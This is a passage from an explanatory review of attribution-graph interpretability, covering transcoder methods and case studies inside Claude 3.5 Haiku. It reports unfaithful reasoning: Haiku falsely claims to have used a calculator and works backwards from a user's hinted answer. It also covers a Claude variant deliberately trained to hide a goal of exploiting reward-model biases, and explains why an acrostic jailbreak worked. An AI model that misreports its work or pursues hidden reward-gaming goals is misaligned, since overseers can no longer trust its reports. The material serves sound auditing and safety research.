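Graph scores favour the cross-layer design. On a prompt about patent examiners that ends in "telephone", the 18L graph had a replacement score of 0.61 with the CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. Completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. Per-layer transcoders explain most individual steps about as well as the CLT, but their paths are longer and so more likely to pass through an error node.

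Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, an open model, and found the same advantage. CLTs generally had better replacement scores, even with the same number of parameters. But better imitation didn't always produce a better graph. Adding a direct linear connection to each per-layer transcoder reduced its reconstruction error but not the share of influence passing through errors. Fine-tuning the whole replacement model brought its predictions closer to GPT-2's, again without raising the replacement score.

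The number of active features complicates such comparisons, because a higher replacement score can reflect a more crowded graph. *Cross-Layer TopK* describes a CLT that divides a fixed number of active features among the layers as each token requires. Over 100 prompts, it had the highest replacement score of four designs, 0.04 above a version with the same total but a fixed number per layer. A JumpReLU design came second despite having the worst reconstruction error. It used 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for the top design, and with more features, influence has more paths that bypass the error nodes.

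*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* argues for judging the replacement model as a whole, without adding the errors back. If the replacement model explains the behaviour, it should produce that behaviour on its own and respond to interventions as the original model does.

In one of two tests of the response to interventions, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph on 20 prompts and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. Some of this agreement is built in, for the same reason that direct edges almost always pass.

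In the second test, they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared how the two responded. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew substantially over later layers. The responses differed more in size than in direction, possibly because the local model's normalisation is frozen. Larger CLTs did slightly worse. I would therefore trust what a graph shows about neighbouring layers much more than a chain it shows running through the whole model, unless a separate experiment supports the chain.

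### When the graph is incomplete or misleading

Error nodes can hide the part of the computation that matters most. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model refused a malware request written in scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The CLT had probably seen little text like this in training. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes hide the important circuits in many other cases.

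The graphs also show only active features, so they miss features that matter because something has switched them off. For example, a graph for a famous name would omit Claude's features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when Claude recognises a name. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method works only if someone already suspects which comparison to make.

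Other features are too specific. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but each "say during" feature was active on only some. These features became narrower as the CLT grew, so training a larger CLT, the obvious remedy for error nodes, makes this problem worse. Grouping features by hand helps, but different prompts may activate different members of a group, which makes it hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism.

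The most basic risk is that the CLT gets the right output by different steps from the model's. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features activating one another in turn, which the CLT graph left out. If 18L does work that way, the shorter graph is easier to read but wrong about the mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues describe a similar problem with arithmetic. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Transcoders find separate features for different combinations of inputs, which may match the model's answers while splitting up the structure that produces them.

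Because an attribution graph covers only one prompt, it can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Virtual weights along the residual stream don't depend on the prompt, so they might seem to offer a general circuit. The trouble is interference. With millions of features sharing one stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues filter the weights by how often features are active together:

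adjusted weight = virtual weight × average(a_s × a_t) / average(a_t)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target. This makes many more of the strongest connections readable, but it handles inhibition badly. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used only unusually large weights in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B to guess which tokens activate a feature, then ran those tokens through the model to check. This works for features that respond to particular words, but understanding features that depend on context still requires analyzing actual prompts.

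### Explaining where attention goes

In the Colosseum example, half of the head's attention went to "Colosseum". The graph includes that number but doesn't show where it came from, because freezing attention leaves out the head's QK circuit. Dunefsky and colleagues had pointed out this limitation in 2024. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where it made their graphs "essentially useless", including simple induction and multiple-choice questions.

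Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill the gap. A head's attention score compares the residual stream at two positions, and each stream is approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = sum over pairs of a_q × a_k × (v_q · W_QK v_k) + bias and error terms

Here q is a feature at the position that is attending, k is a feature at the position it might attend to, a is a feature's activation, v is its direction, and W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a "needs a location" feature is active at 2 on "in", a "landmark" feature is active at 4 on "Colosseum", and the term in brackets is 0.5. That pair adds 4 to the score. Sorting the pairs by size shows which ones contributed most to the head's attention score.

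The researchers also needed to know which heads carried each edge. Transcoder features can be many layers apart, and the number of possible chains of heads between them grows exponentially with the distance. To avoid this, the researchers trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge could pass through more than one head in a row. But this gave up the main benefit of transcoders, because influence through the MLP layers was no longer linear and might hold only for the prompt being studied.

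The method did produce an explanation that frozen attention would have hidden. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first recalls the right colour and then compares it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23.

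This explains attention scores but not the final attention weights. A head's attention is divided among positions, so a full explanation may also need to cover why the other positions received little of it. The method calculates the relevant numbers, but someone has to look through them by hand. Anthropic has since built HeadVis, a tool for studying what a head does across many texts. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has the code and a demonstration with heads from Haiku and the open model Gemma 3.

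The OpenMOSS research group replaced the attention layers as well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer with a larger set of simpler heads, only a few of them active at a time. Each Lorsa head writes in a single direction, so it can serve as a node in the graph much as a transcoder feature does. This should help when the original model spreads one behaviour over several heads.

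In February 2026, OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders to form what it calls complete replacement models, according to the page for its software package, *Llamascopium*. By April, anyone could generate the resulting graphs for Qwen3-1.7B on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) explain in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that selecting an attention node shows which pairs of features made it attend from one position to another. The approach may reduce accuracy. Kamath and colleagues had tried another transcoder-like replacement for attention, but errors built up across the layers until error nodes dominated their graphs.

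The model itself can also be made easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to far fewer positions. Explaining 90% of an average edge then took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2. Computing a graph took several minutes instead of several hours. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can try this, but the graph then describes the retrained model, which may not solve the task the way the original did.

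## What did attribution graphs show inside Claude 3.5 Haiku?

Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku revealed intermediate steps that don't appear in its answers, such as a medical diagnosis that nobody had mentioned and a default tendency to decline questions. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues described these and other cases in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), when Haiku was Anthropic's lightweight production model. Most of the cases required a capable model with chat training but not one in commercial use, and outsiders can download such models. For three of the cases, other researchers had already found related mechanisms in open models.

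### A quarter of the prompts

The researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on roughly a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they highlight come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers therefore present them as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt but not how common it is. The sample also favours mechanisms that the method can detect, so it was unlikely to include, for example, a behaviour that depends mostly on where the model attends.

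The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of changing them, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. They gave most weight to changes in the model's answer, because some of the effects on other features are built in.

A trained reader could often spot the key mechanism in an attribution graph within ten minutes and usually understood the overall picture in an hour or two, but follow-up experiments took longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that even prompts of only tens of words take this much effort.

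### One circuit for three languages?

Haiku can name the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The researchers compared graphs for the three versions of the question to find out whether it uses a separate circuit for each language. All three graphs contained features for smallness and for antonyms, which led to features for largeness. Other features tracked the language from cues such as the opening quotation mark and helped select the right word for "large".

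Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning. These groups were already the candidates for sharing, so the counts can't be used to estimate what fraction of all Haiku's features are shared between languages.

The researchers then changed each part of the question separately:

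| Features suppressed | Features added | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Small size | Heat | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Original language | Another language | The same answer in the new language |

The features added in the first two changes came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, which is the best evidence that the languages share a circuit. But the synonym features changed the answer only when they were about four times as active as on the prompt they came from, and the researchers used six times. These levels are well outside the normal range, so the experiment is stronger evidence of what the features can do than of what they usually do.

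The graphs also miss an important step because the method freezes attention and can't trace changes in it. The antonym features seem to turn "small" into "large" by changing where attention heads attend.

To measure sharing more broadly, the researchers took paragraphs on many topics, had Claude translate them, and compared the features active on each version:

overlap = features active in both texts / features active in either text

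If an English paragraph activates 40 features, its French translation activates 40, and 20 are the same, the overlap is 20 of 60 distinct features, or 33%. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers compared the overlap between translations with the overlap between unrelated paragraphs.

Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than those of a smaller in-house model, especially between languages with different scripts. Anthropic reports a more than twofold difference and attributes it to scale. That is hard to establish from only two models, because they may also differ in training data and the researchers used a separate transcoder for each.

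English still had a special role. The shared "large" features often had stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones. This fits an earlier finding by Wendler and colleagues that intermediate representations in the open Llama 2 models were multilingual but closest to English. Any model fluent in several languages would have suited the basic experiment, but Haiku's graphs showed in more detail how the operation, the word and the language combine.

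Claude may share features across formats as well as languages. The October 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary results, describes visual features that Claude uses across ordinary text, ASCII art and SVG, a format that represents images as code.

### Declining to answer by default

When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and says it can't find a record of him. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". The name is invented, so the model has no information about him in either case.

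The graph suggests that Haiku declines to answer by default in a chat. Features for the chat format directly activate a group of "can't answer" features. A group of features for unfamiliar names also activates them, and seems to respond to any name unless something suppresses it. When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

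Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt made Haiku name a sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the Jordan question, and the interventions that did work had to be unusually strong. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether changing it will alter the model's behaviour, which could help researchers choose better features to test.

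The circuit may also explain some real mistakes. Haiku credited Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Several of the known-answer and known-person features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Haiku declined to answer. Haiku also declined when asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, but it invented one when the researchers activated the same features. Recognising a name may therefore be enough to switch off Haiku's default of declining to answer, even when it doesn't know the requested fact.

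The main idea had a precedent in open models. Four months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had found features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They used public sparse autoencoders, so they didn't have to train their own. They also repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B.

They tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Each feature then received a score:

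separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

A feature that is active on 80% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.75. The best features separated known from unknown entities for all four kinds of entity and appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

On 100 questions about unknown entities, increasing the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the smaller Gemma model refuse to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama. The autoencoders were trained on base models, which have no chat training, yet the features controlled refusals in the chat models. Chat training therefore seems to have reused features the base models already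 had.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that the unknown-entity feature reduced attention to the name in certain heads that normally retrieve facts about the entity. The Haiku graphs couldn't show this effect because they held attention fixed, but they did provide an account of what switches the "can't answer" features on and off. The Haiku study therefore has more detail on the connections between features than the open-model study, which has broader evidence for the features themselves.

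Anthropic later found that an instruction to play a character can produce the same kind of response. In the August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Isaac Kauvar told Haiku that it was a preschool student and asked for the square root of 27. Haiku replied that it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks, although it normally answers the question correctly. The graph showed a path from "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for playing a child, which promoted "I don't know". Without the instruction, strengthening one of these features threefold made Haiku answer a question about its age with "I'm 5 years old!"

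A feature for difficult problems also contributed. It was active for the square root of 27 but not for the square root of 25, which the supposed preschooler answered. Strengthening the feature on the easier question made a refusal more likely. Anthropic describes these updates as comparable to preliminary results at a lab meeting, and this finding is based on very few prompts.

### A diagnosis missing from the prompt

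In the medical case, a 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which one other symptom a clinician should ask about, Haiku is most likely to answer visual disturbances or protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

The word "preeclampsia" isn't in the prompt, but features for the condition were active, including some that respond most strongly to the word itself. These preeclampsia features received their largest input from features for pregnancy, followed by features for blood pressure. They then promoted features for other symptoms that would support the diagnosis. Haiku also had active features for gallbladder and bile-duct disorders, which can cause similar pain.

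When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of those other disorders. This is a strong result for a single case, because the change makes medical sense and the graph already contained the alternative.

The graphs were less clear in harder cases. When given a case of a man with fatigue, shortness of breath and swollen ankles, Haiku asked about chest pain. The graph linked the swelling and breathlessness to heart failure, but features for a possible heart attack received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether Haiku was comparing the two diagnoses or just associating heart trouble with chest pain. In another case, a sudden headache activated features for meningitis, although that wasn't a particularly likely diagnosis.

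This study required a model with more medical knowledge than GPT-2 small is likely to have, but a capable open model would allow the same experiment. The researchers cite no earlier circuit study of medical diagnosis in a language model, so the contribution is partly the choice of subject.

### Refusing a harmful request

Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia because mixing them creates a toxic gas. It will write one for either chemical alone, so the refusal depends on recognising that the combination is dangerous.

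Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues traced the attribution graph back from "I". To stop the refusal, they had to intervene further upstream than earlier work on other models had suggested, on features that represent harm in general. Arditi and colleagues had found a single direction that controls refusals in open chat models. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this direction may represent harm more than the act of refusing, or that Haiku may just have stronger safety training.

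The researchers then looked beyond the one prompt to 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals. Some responded to particular dangers, such as hidden access points in hacked software, and were mostly active on ordinary web text. These fed into more general features for harmful requests, which were mostly active in chats. Transcoders that the team trained without chat data contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate dangers from ordinary text and that chat training later connects them to a common refusal mechanism.

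Results from open models complicate this account. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models already refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models, while both refused about 3% of harmless ones. It also reports that a vector from the chat model could trigger or prevent refusals in the corresponding base model. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training appeared to strengthen an existing mechanism.

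LLaMA 1 7B's training data predates ChatGPT, so it can't have learned to refuse by reading ChatGPT's replies. Newer base models may have learned this way, since their training data can include chatbot text even before any chat training. Outsiders could compare the base and chat versions of open models because developers often release both, but only Anthropic could make this comparison for Claude.

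### Why did one jailbreak work?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. In the example the researchers studied, the first letters of an innocent-looking phrase spelled the name of a weapon. The prompt told Haiku to put the letters together and explain how to make the weapon. Haiku wrote the word, began to comply, and refused at the start of the next sentence.

The graph suggests that Haiku had not decoded the word when it failed to object. Separate groups of features each promoted one or more letters, and their effects added up to the right output without activating a representation of the whole word. Haiku also had about a 10% chance of misspelling the word, which fits this piecemeal process.

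Once the word was in the text, Haiku could process it like any other. Features for the weapon were active, but those for harmful requests mostly weren't. Haiku didn't connect the weapon with the earlier request for instructions until it had restated that request in its own reply.

To test this, the researchers activated a feature for making the weapon at ten times its later strength, immediately after Haiku wrote the word. This activated the harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. Activating features that responded to the weapon in general only raised the probability of refusing from almost nothing to 6% at most.

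Even after harmful-request features became active, Haiku usually finished its sentence before "new sentence" features helped it switch to refusing. It complied for longer when the prompt discouraged punctuation, as this explanation predicts. Experiments inside the model were harder to interpret. Suppressing the "new sentence" features with attention frozen mostly produced a more direct refusal, but when attention could change in response to the same suppression, Haiku continued to comply. The important step therefore seems to happen through attention, in a way the graph can't show.

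This case required a model that normally refuses such requests but can still be tricked, as many open chat models can. But a jailbreak that works on Haiku may fail on another model or succeed for a different reason, so testing this explanation exactly requires Haiku itself.

### Written reasoning that came after the answer

Language models often write out steps before giving an answer, but those steps don't always describe how the model reached it. The researchers compared three maths problems in which Haiku showed its working.

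One problem required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed Haiku finding the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't readily calculate. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and gave a number. The graph contained no sign of a real calculation, though error nodes could have hidden one.

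In the third problem, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user said that they had worked out the answer as 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it got this number by dividing the suggested answer by 5:

4 / 5 = 0.8, which gives 5 × 0.8 = 4

Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working on the cosine problem consistently arrived at the new suggestion, but on the square-root problem Haiku still found the correct answer, though sometimes with second-guessing.

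Anyone who could query Claude could have changed the hint and shown that the working depended on it. The graph added evidence that Haiku got from the hint to the working through a division it never wrote down. The graph didn't explain why Haiku used the hint, because that again depends on attention.

The researchers chose these examples with a good idea of what they would find. An auditor looking for misleading reasoning in ordinary use wouldn't have that advantage. Chat models that write out their reasoning are freely available, so access to a production model wasn't essential to the experiment. That access matters more for judging whether Claude's own explanations are trustworthy.

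### A model with a hidden goal

The last case used a variant of Claude that Anthropic had altered. Sam Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others had trained it to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's responses during training. The training data included fictional documents about a study of these biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for satisfying some of the biases and penalised it for mentioning them.

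The model also began to satisfy reward models' biases that it had only read about. For example, it added verses about the task to its poems, although it had never been rewarded for this. This suggested a general tendency to do what reward models favor, in addition to separate learned habits.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 10 million features on this model and found one that represented the biases described in the documents. It was active in all 100 short chats they tested, whatever the topic. When they removed the chat format, it was active in only one of the 100 texts. That text was a request for a poem, which happened to relate to a bias. Training had apparently tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant role.

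The researchers then suppressed this feature and others related to it. The table shows the effect on behaviours that the model had never received a reward for, plus one that it had:

| Situation | Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of a requested poem | Starts a verse about the task | 48% | 12% |
| List of law schools | Advises calling 911 about crimes | 42% | 6% |
| List of law schools | Urges the user to vote (rewarded in training) | 56% | 0% |

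Another rewarded bias was adding chocolate to recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, the model answered "Chocolate", but most of the influence on that answer came from paths that bypassed the bias features. Training seems to have created a more direct link between recipes and chocolate. Even so, setting the bias features to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables".

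The researchers needed weights and a specially trained variant of Claude, which was not the version customers used. Someone with enough computing power could apply the same kind of training to an open model and then look for the goal. The experiment also doesn't show that the method can reliably find a secret goal, because the researchers already knew the goal and the transcoder's training data included documents about it. They caution that if their method found no problem in a model, this would be only very modest evidence that the model is safe.

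### Parts that resemble GPT-2's

The graphs often contained late features that were active just before a particular word but lowered that word's score. For example, one lowered the score of "Austin" when it was the likely next word. GPT-2 small's negative attention heads have a similar effect. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the features regulate Haiku's confidence but don't know why they are so common.

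Haiku also usually reached an answer by parallel routes, like the two that led 18L to "basketball". Suppressing only one route may reveal little, as with GPT-2's name movers.

### Counting characters to break a line

Many text files limit each line to a fixed number of characters. If the limit is 40 and the current line has 36, the word "sun" fits after a space (36 + 1 + 3 = 40), but "morning" would bring the total to 44. When the next word is "morning", a model has to predict a line break first, even though its input is tokens and doesn't include the width of the text.

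In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Haiku counts the characters in a line of text by adding up the lengths of its tokens. It represents the running total as a position on a curve in its activations. The curve passes through several dimensions, and nearby totals have nearby positions. Individual features respond to overlapping stretches of the curve. To use invented numbers, one feature might be most active around 20 characters and its neighbour around 25. The researchers compare these features to place cells, which are neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular location.

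Attention heads then "twist" the curves for the current count and the line width relative to each other, which lets Haiku estimate how much room remains. The model combines that estimate with the length of the next word to determine whether to break the line. Gurnee and colleagues tested this explanation with interventions. They also constructed character sequences that disrupted the count, and they compare these sequences to visual illusions.

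Attribution graphs alone would split this curve into many features, as they may do with the helix that represents numbers. The line-breaking study addressed this by analyzing the geometry directly as well as using features. It also explained part of what attention does.

Outsiders could test this finding because the task is easy to reproduce. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports how well various open models predicted line breaks in long documents split into lines of limited width. The researchers trained simple classifiers to locate information about position in each layer and used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation, to examine its shape. In these tests, size alone didn't determine how well a model handled line breaks.

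HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) used open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, to repeat part of Anthropic's work, and reported a result contrary to Anthropic's. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested whether similar curves represent other ordered quantities, namely bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B.

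Simple curves with overlapping features appeared when the model could work out the quantity from the current token. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. Character counting also combines information from several positions, yet Haiku represents it on a neat curve. The difference could come from the task or the model, and only testing the same tasks on Haiku would show which. Architecture also seems to matter, since the twisting was 4 to 10 times as strong in Qwen3-4B.

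### A shared workspace in Claude

In July 2026, Anthropic published a broader study on the Transformer Circuits Thread about what the company calls a global workspace, a set of representations that Claude can use for many different tasks. The name comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available throughout the brain.

In an example from the summary *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*, once the workspace represents France, Claude can use that representation to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, Claude could still converse normally, use correct grammar and recall simple facts, but it lost what the summary calls higher-order cognitive functions.

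The workspace finding is closer to an account of how information passes between many circuits than to a description of a circuit for one behaviour, such as the antonym or medical circuit. It could help explain why the same intermediate concept works in different questions. The blocking experiment provides causal evidence that the workspace matters, but doesn't establish that Claude is conscious.

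Anthropic invited outside experts to respond before publication. Neel Nanda, who wrote one of the commentaries (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

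## Do the two approaches agree when they examine the same behaviour?

Older circuit studies and attribution graphs mostly agree about which information a model uses and roughly where, but they often describe the steps differently. Studies of attention heads can explain why a model attends to one word instead of another, which attribution graphs usually can't. The graphs also tend to split a computation into many narrow features where other methods find a few components or a geometric pattern.

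Five behaviours allow a comparison:

| Behaviour | Attribution graph | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Heads in small in-house models | Consistent, but only the head analysis explains the choice of word |
| Choosing an answer letter | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Heads in Chinchilla | Probably compatible, though the graph misses the main step |
| Picking a later year | GPT-2 small | Heads, MLP layers and neurons in GPT-2 small | Same route, different parts |
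| Adding two numbers | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Neurons and number representations in open models | Close match with the neurons, but no sign of the geometry |
| Recalling a fact in two steps | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The same method on Gemma-2-2B | Same pattern in both models |

The third row is the most informative about method, because both studies used the same open model. In the last row, the method is nearly the same but the model differs.

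### Repeating "Sally"

Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and it continued with "Sally". The graph has direct edges from features for the word "Sally" to features that promote saying "Sally", and to the "Sally" logit. This shows that Haiku copied the name from earlier in the text, but not why it copied that word rather than another.

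Head analysis shows that an induction head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word, "Aunt". The researchers acknowledged that, on this prompt, their method could count as a step backwards from the 2021 work on two-layer models.

The two accounts are compatible, but neither confirms the other. For Haiku, the matching step is a reasonable guess based on much smaller models, and the graph can't test it. Kamath and colleagues later addressed this gap with a method that traces attention scores to pairs of features.

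### Choosing the right letter

Multiple-choice questions cause the same problem, and here the missing step is harder to guess. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C. Haiku chose B. The graph traces the answer to features active just after the letter "B" in the question and to a direct path from the letter itself. It doesn't show how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct.

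Investigating further by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were important to the answer. Attention heads probably attend to them when the model answers, but the researchers admitted that much of their account was conjecture. Alternatively, Haiku may give "B" and "1945" a shared internal label and use it to attend straight back to the letter.

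Two years earlier, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had studied the same kind of task at the level of attention heads in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They used the 70-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's in-house research model, because the smaller versions couldn't do the task. On a standard set of four-option questions, the 7-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the largest version managed 68%. The smaller model reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. It could apparently identify some correct answers but not match them to their letters.

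The researchers calculated how much each head and MLP layer directly favoured the correct letter:

net contribution = contribution to the correct letter − average contribution to A, B, C and D

For example, a head that adds 3 to the logit of B and 1 to those of each of the other letters has a net contribution of 1.5 when B is correct. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP layers) supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. Patching in all 45 from a question with a different answer was enough to make Chinchilla mostly choose that question's letter.

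At the end of the prompt, "content gatherer" heads attend to the text of the correct option. "Correct letter" heads then use that information to attend to the matching letter and copy it. This order makes sense because a transformer can't attend to later tokens. In "(B) 1945", the letter comes before the date, so the residual stream at "B" can't contain information about 1945. Chinchilla probably identifies the correct option at the end of the prompt and then attends back to its letter.

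Lieberum and colleagues also investigated how the "correct letter" heads identify the right letter. They could compress the relevant queries and keys to three dimensions without making the heads less effective. In this space, the keys for the four letters form the corners of a tetrahedron. The researchers guessed that the heads were selecting "the Nth item in a list", which should work whatever the labels are.

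That guess was only partly right. Changing the punctuation between options made little difference, but the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance when the labels were random capital letters. Chinchilla itself did badly when the labels were numbers. The heads therefore seem to combine general information about position in a list with something specific to A, B, C and D.

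The Chinchilla and Haiku results are compatible, since both suggest that the model identifies the right option first and then uses attention to retrieve its letter. The Chinchilla account is more complete because the researchers measured where the attention heads attended. Neither study explains how the model works out which option is right. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately left that question out, while the Anthropic team found features for correct answers but couldn't say what activated them.

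Both teams had full access to a closed model, and Anthropic could have run the same head analysis on Haiku, so access doesn't explain the difference between their findings.

### Picking a later year

GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with two digits that are usually greater than 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced this behaviour with path patching, the method that earlier researchers had used on the name task. They measured it with one number:

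probability difference = total probability of later years − total probability of the rest

GPT-2's average over 10,000 sentences was 81.7%. To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced a component's input with its input from a sentence in which the war began in 1701. A component that promotes years after the start year will then promote every year after 01, including wrong answers such as 15.

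In the first stage of the resulting circuit, seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 attend to the start year and pass it to the end of the sentence. In the second, the last four MLP layers (8 to 11) do the comparison. Layers 9 and 10 promote the years after the start year, layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them, and layer 8 affects the output mostly through the other three layers. When the researchers gave the rest of the model the 1701 sentences, the circuit still achieved a probability difference of 72.7%. When they corrupted the circuit instead and left everything else intact, the figure fell to −36.6%, which means GPT-2 preferred the wrong years.

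No single neuron makes the comparison. Each neuron promotes and suppresses a fixed pattern of years, and its activation changes only the strength of that pattern. The correct pattern, however, depends on the start year. A neuron that promotes every year above 50 is useful when the war starts in 1750, but when the war starts in 1720, it fails to promote the valid end years from 21 to 50. The researchers found that the combined output of the ten most important of layer 10's 3,072 neurons already roughly computed greater-than.

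GPT-2 also uses this circuit where it shouldn't. When the sentence gives the year a war *ended* and the model has to fill in the year it started, GPT-2 still predicts a later year, using the same components. It fails differently on "17YY is smaller than 17", where YY stands for any two digits. The circuit could solve this, but GPT-2 relies on other components and repeats YY.

The interpretability company Goodfire later examined the same behaviour with an attribution graph in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small. They built a graph for one prompt, about a war that began in 1711, and selected the features that contributed most to the ten most likely answers. They then varied the start year to see what each feature did.

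| Feature | Start years that activate it | Years it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Large numbers | Nearly all | Mainly above 60 |
| Narrow comparison | 06 to 14 | 10 to about 30 |
| Single year | 11 | Around 11 |
| Small numbers | Below 27 | Low years, while suppressing higher ones |
| Parity | Odd years | Even years |

The graph shows the same overall route as the earlier circuit. Information flows from the start year to the end of the sentence, where features in later layers promote larger numbers. Both studies also found that many imperfect contributions add up to produce the comparison.

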